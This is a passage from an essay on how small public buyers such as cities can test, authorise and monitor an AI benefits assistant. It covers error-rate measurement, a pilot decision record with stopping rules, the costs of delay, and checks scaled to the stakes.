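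The assistant answers 264 questions correctly, or 88%, so the seller's figure of 90% could well be true. But 12 of the answers contain serious errors, and 9 of those are among the 60 questions about disability benefits and appeals. The serious error rate is 15% for those 60 questions and 1.25% for the other 240. Confirming the seller's accuracy claim would not have revealed this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
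|---|---|
| Finding | Serious errors in 9 of 60 answers on disability and appeals, and in 3 of 240 on other topics |
| Recommendation | The benefits manager advises a pilot that excludes disability and appeals |
| Decision | The deputy director authorises the pilot, because a third of callers hang up before reaching a person |
| Authorised use | General questions in English about how to apply, which documents to bring and when offices open, using version 4.2 |
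| Unknown risks accepted | The serious error rate could be as high as about 3%, and nobody has tested long conversations |
| Conditions | The assistant passes excluded topics to staff, who also review every answer the same day and contact residents about serious errors |
| Reasons to stop | Eight serious errors in any set of 200 answers, or a change of model before the city has re-tested it |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 or 2,000 enquiries, whichever comes first |
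| Withdrawal | The web team restores the old contact form, and the telephone line stays open throughout |

At the measured error rate of 1.25%, the city should expect about 25 serious errors in 2,000 answers, so the daily review is essential. The pilot would produce about 32 answers per working day, and at two minutes each, a caseworker could review them in about an hour. The true error rate may be higher than 1.25% because the city chose which topics to exclude after seeing the results. The pilot's new questions will provide a better estimate.

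The stopping rule has to distinguish a real problem from bad luck. If the true rate of serious errors is 1.25%, the chance that any of the ten sets of 200 answers contains eight or more is about 4%. If the true rate is 5%, the first set has a nearly 80% chance of triggering the rule.

A different official could refuse on the same finding. If callers already reached a person within two minutes, the assistant would offer residents much less, and 25 serious errors might be too many even with a daily review. The next official could then see from the record what would need to change.

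### Expertise, delay and ritual

Small buyers often lack the expertise to assess AI, as people on both sides of the FactSheet interviews acknowledged. But grading an assistant's answers about benefits requires caseworkers, and even a small city has them. A small test can also catch common faults. If the assistant makes a serious error in 5% of its answers, a test of 60 questions has a 95% chance of revealing at least one.

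A 60-question test is too small to establish that serious errors are rare, but buyers can pool their results. If five cities each contributed 60 questions and the assistant made no serious errors on any of them, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1% for questions like theirs. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that coalition members share their experiences as purchasers. Under M-25-22, the US government is building an online collection of tools and advice for AI buyers, but only federal executive agencies may use it, not the cities that probably need it most. Even a pooled test won't reveal a hidden security weakness, so a small buyer should rely on a specialist review for that or keep sensitive data out of the system.

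Delay can harm people too. Suppose the assistant would help 40 residents a month claim money they would otherwise miss. A two-week test would deprive about 20 of them of that help. But without the test, the city would let the assistant answer questions about disability and appeals. With 400 such questions a month and a serious error rate of 15%, it would mislead 60 people a month. If the two harms are equally bad, avoiding those errors would make up for the two-week delay in about ten days. A year-long review would deprive 480 residents of help and take eight months to make up for, which is a good argument for short tests and capped pilots.

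A harder objection to answer is that more records will become another formality. The FactSheet began as a way to scrutinise vendors, but many vendors used it to advertise. Officials could just as easily copy the "unknown risks" from last year's decision into this year's.

A review may have become a ritual if its records never change a decision. Suppose a city thinks that about one proposed system in ten deserves refusal, yet it has approved 40 in a row. If the systems were independent, the chance that all 40 deserved approval would be about 1.5%. Sellers may have kept their worst products away, so the approvals alone don't show that the reviews are ineffective. The city could check by submitting a fictional application with an obvious flaw, such as a test of the wrong version, and seeing whether anyone objects. Keeping the record to one page and dropping any entry that nobody has used in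 a year would also help.

### Checks in proportion to the stakes

A buyer that demands the same check for every system will waste effort on harmless ones and rush the dangerous ones. A buyer can instead set a budget for each test by multiplying the chance of a serious fault, the harm it would do before anyone noticed, and the chance that the test would find it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault and a test would find it 60% of the time. The test is worth up to $300 if the fault would do $5,000 of harm, and up to $300,000 if it would do $5 million. The inputs will be guesses, but they are enough to show that a $20,000 test is clearly too expensive in the first case and well worth buying in the second.

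| Use | Check before use | Who decides, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Staff draft routine internal emails | Read the seller's documents and check data security | A team manager, for a year |
| Residents get general information | Test on 60 to 300 of the buyer's own cases, then run a capped pilot | A senior manager, for three to twelve months |
| Staff use summaries to decide benefit claims | A larger hidden test that counts omissions and compares groups, then a silent trial | The head of the service, for six months, with a public record |
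| An error could kill someone or do harm that nobody can reverse | Independent validation for that exact use, with deep access to the system | The head of the institution, with a tested way to stop |

The amounts and periods are starting points, and a buyer should adjust them as it learns how often its checks find a problem. It should also account for how easily people would notice an error. Staff who draft an email can read it before they send it, but a caseworker can't see a medical condition that the summary left out.

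The stakes can rise without a new purchase. A team with permission to draft internal emails with an AI tool may start using it for letters that refuse benefits. The seller and the model are the same, and the security approval is still valid, but nobody has authorised the new use.
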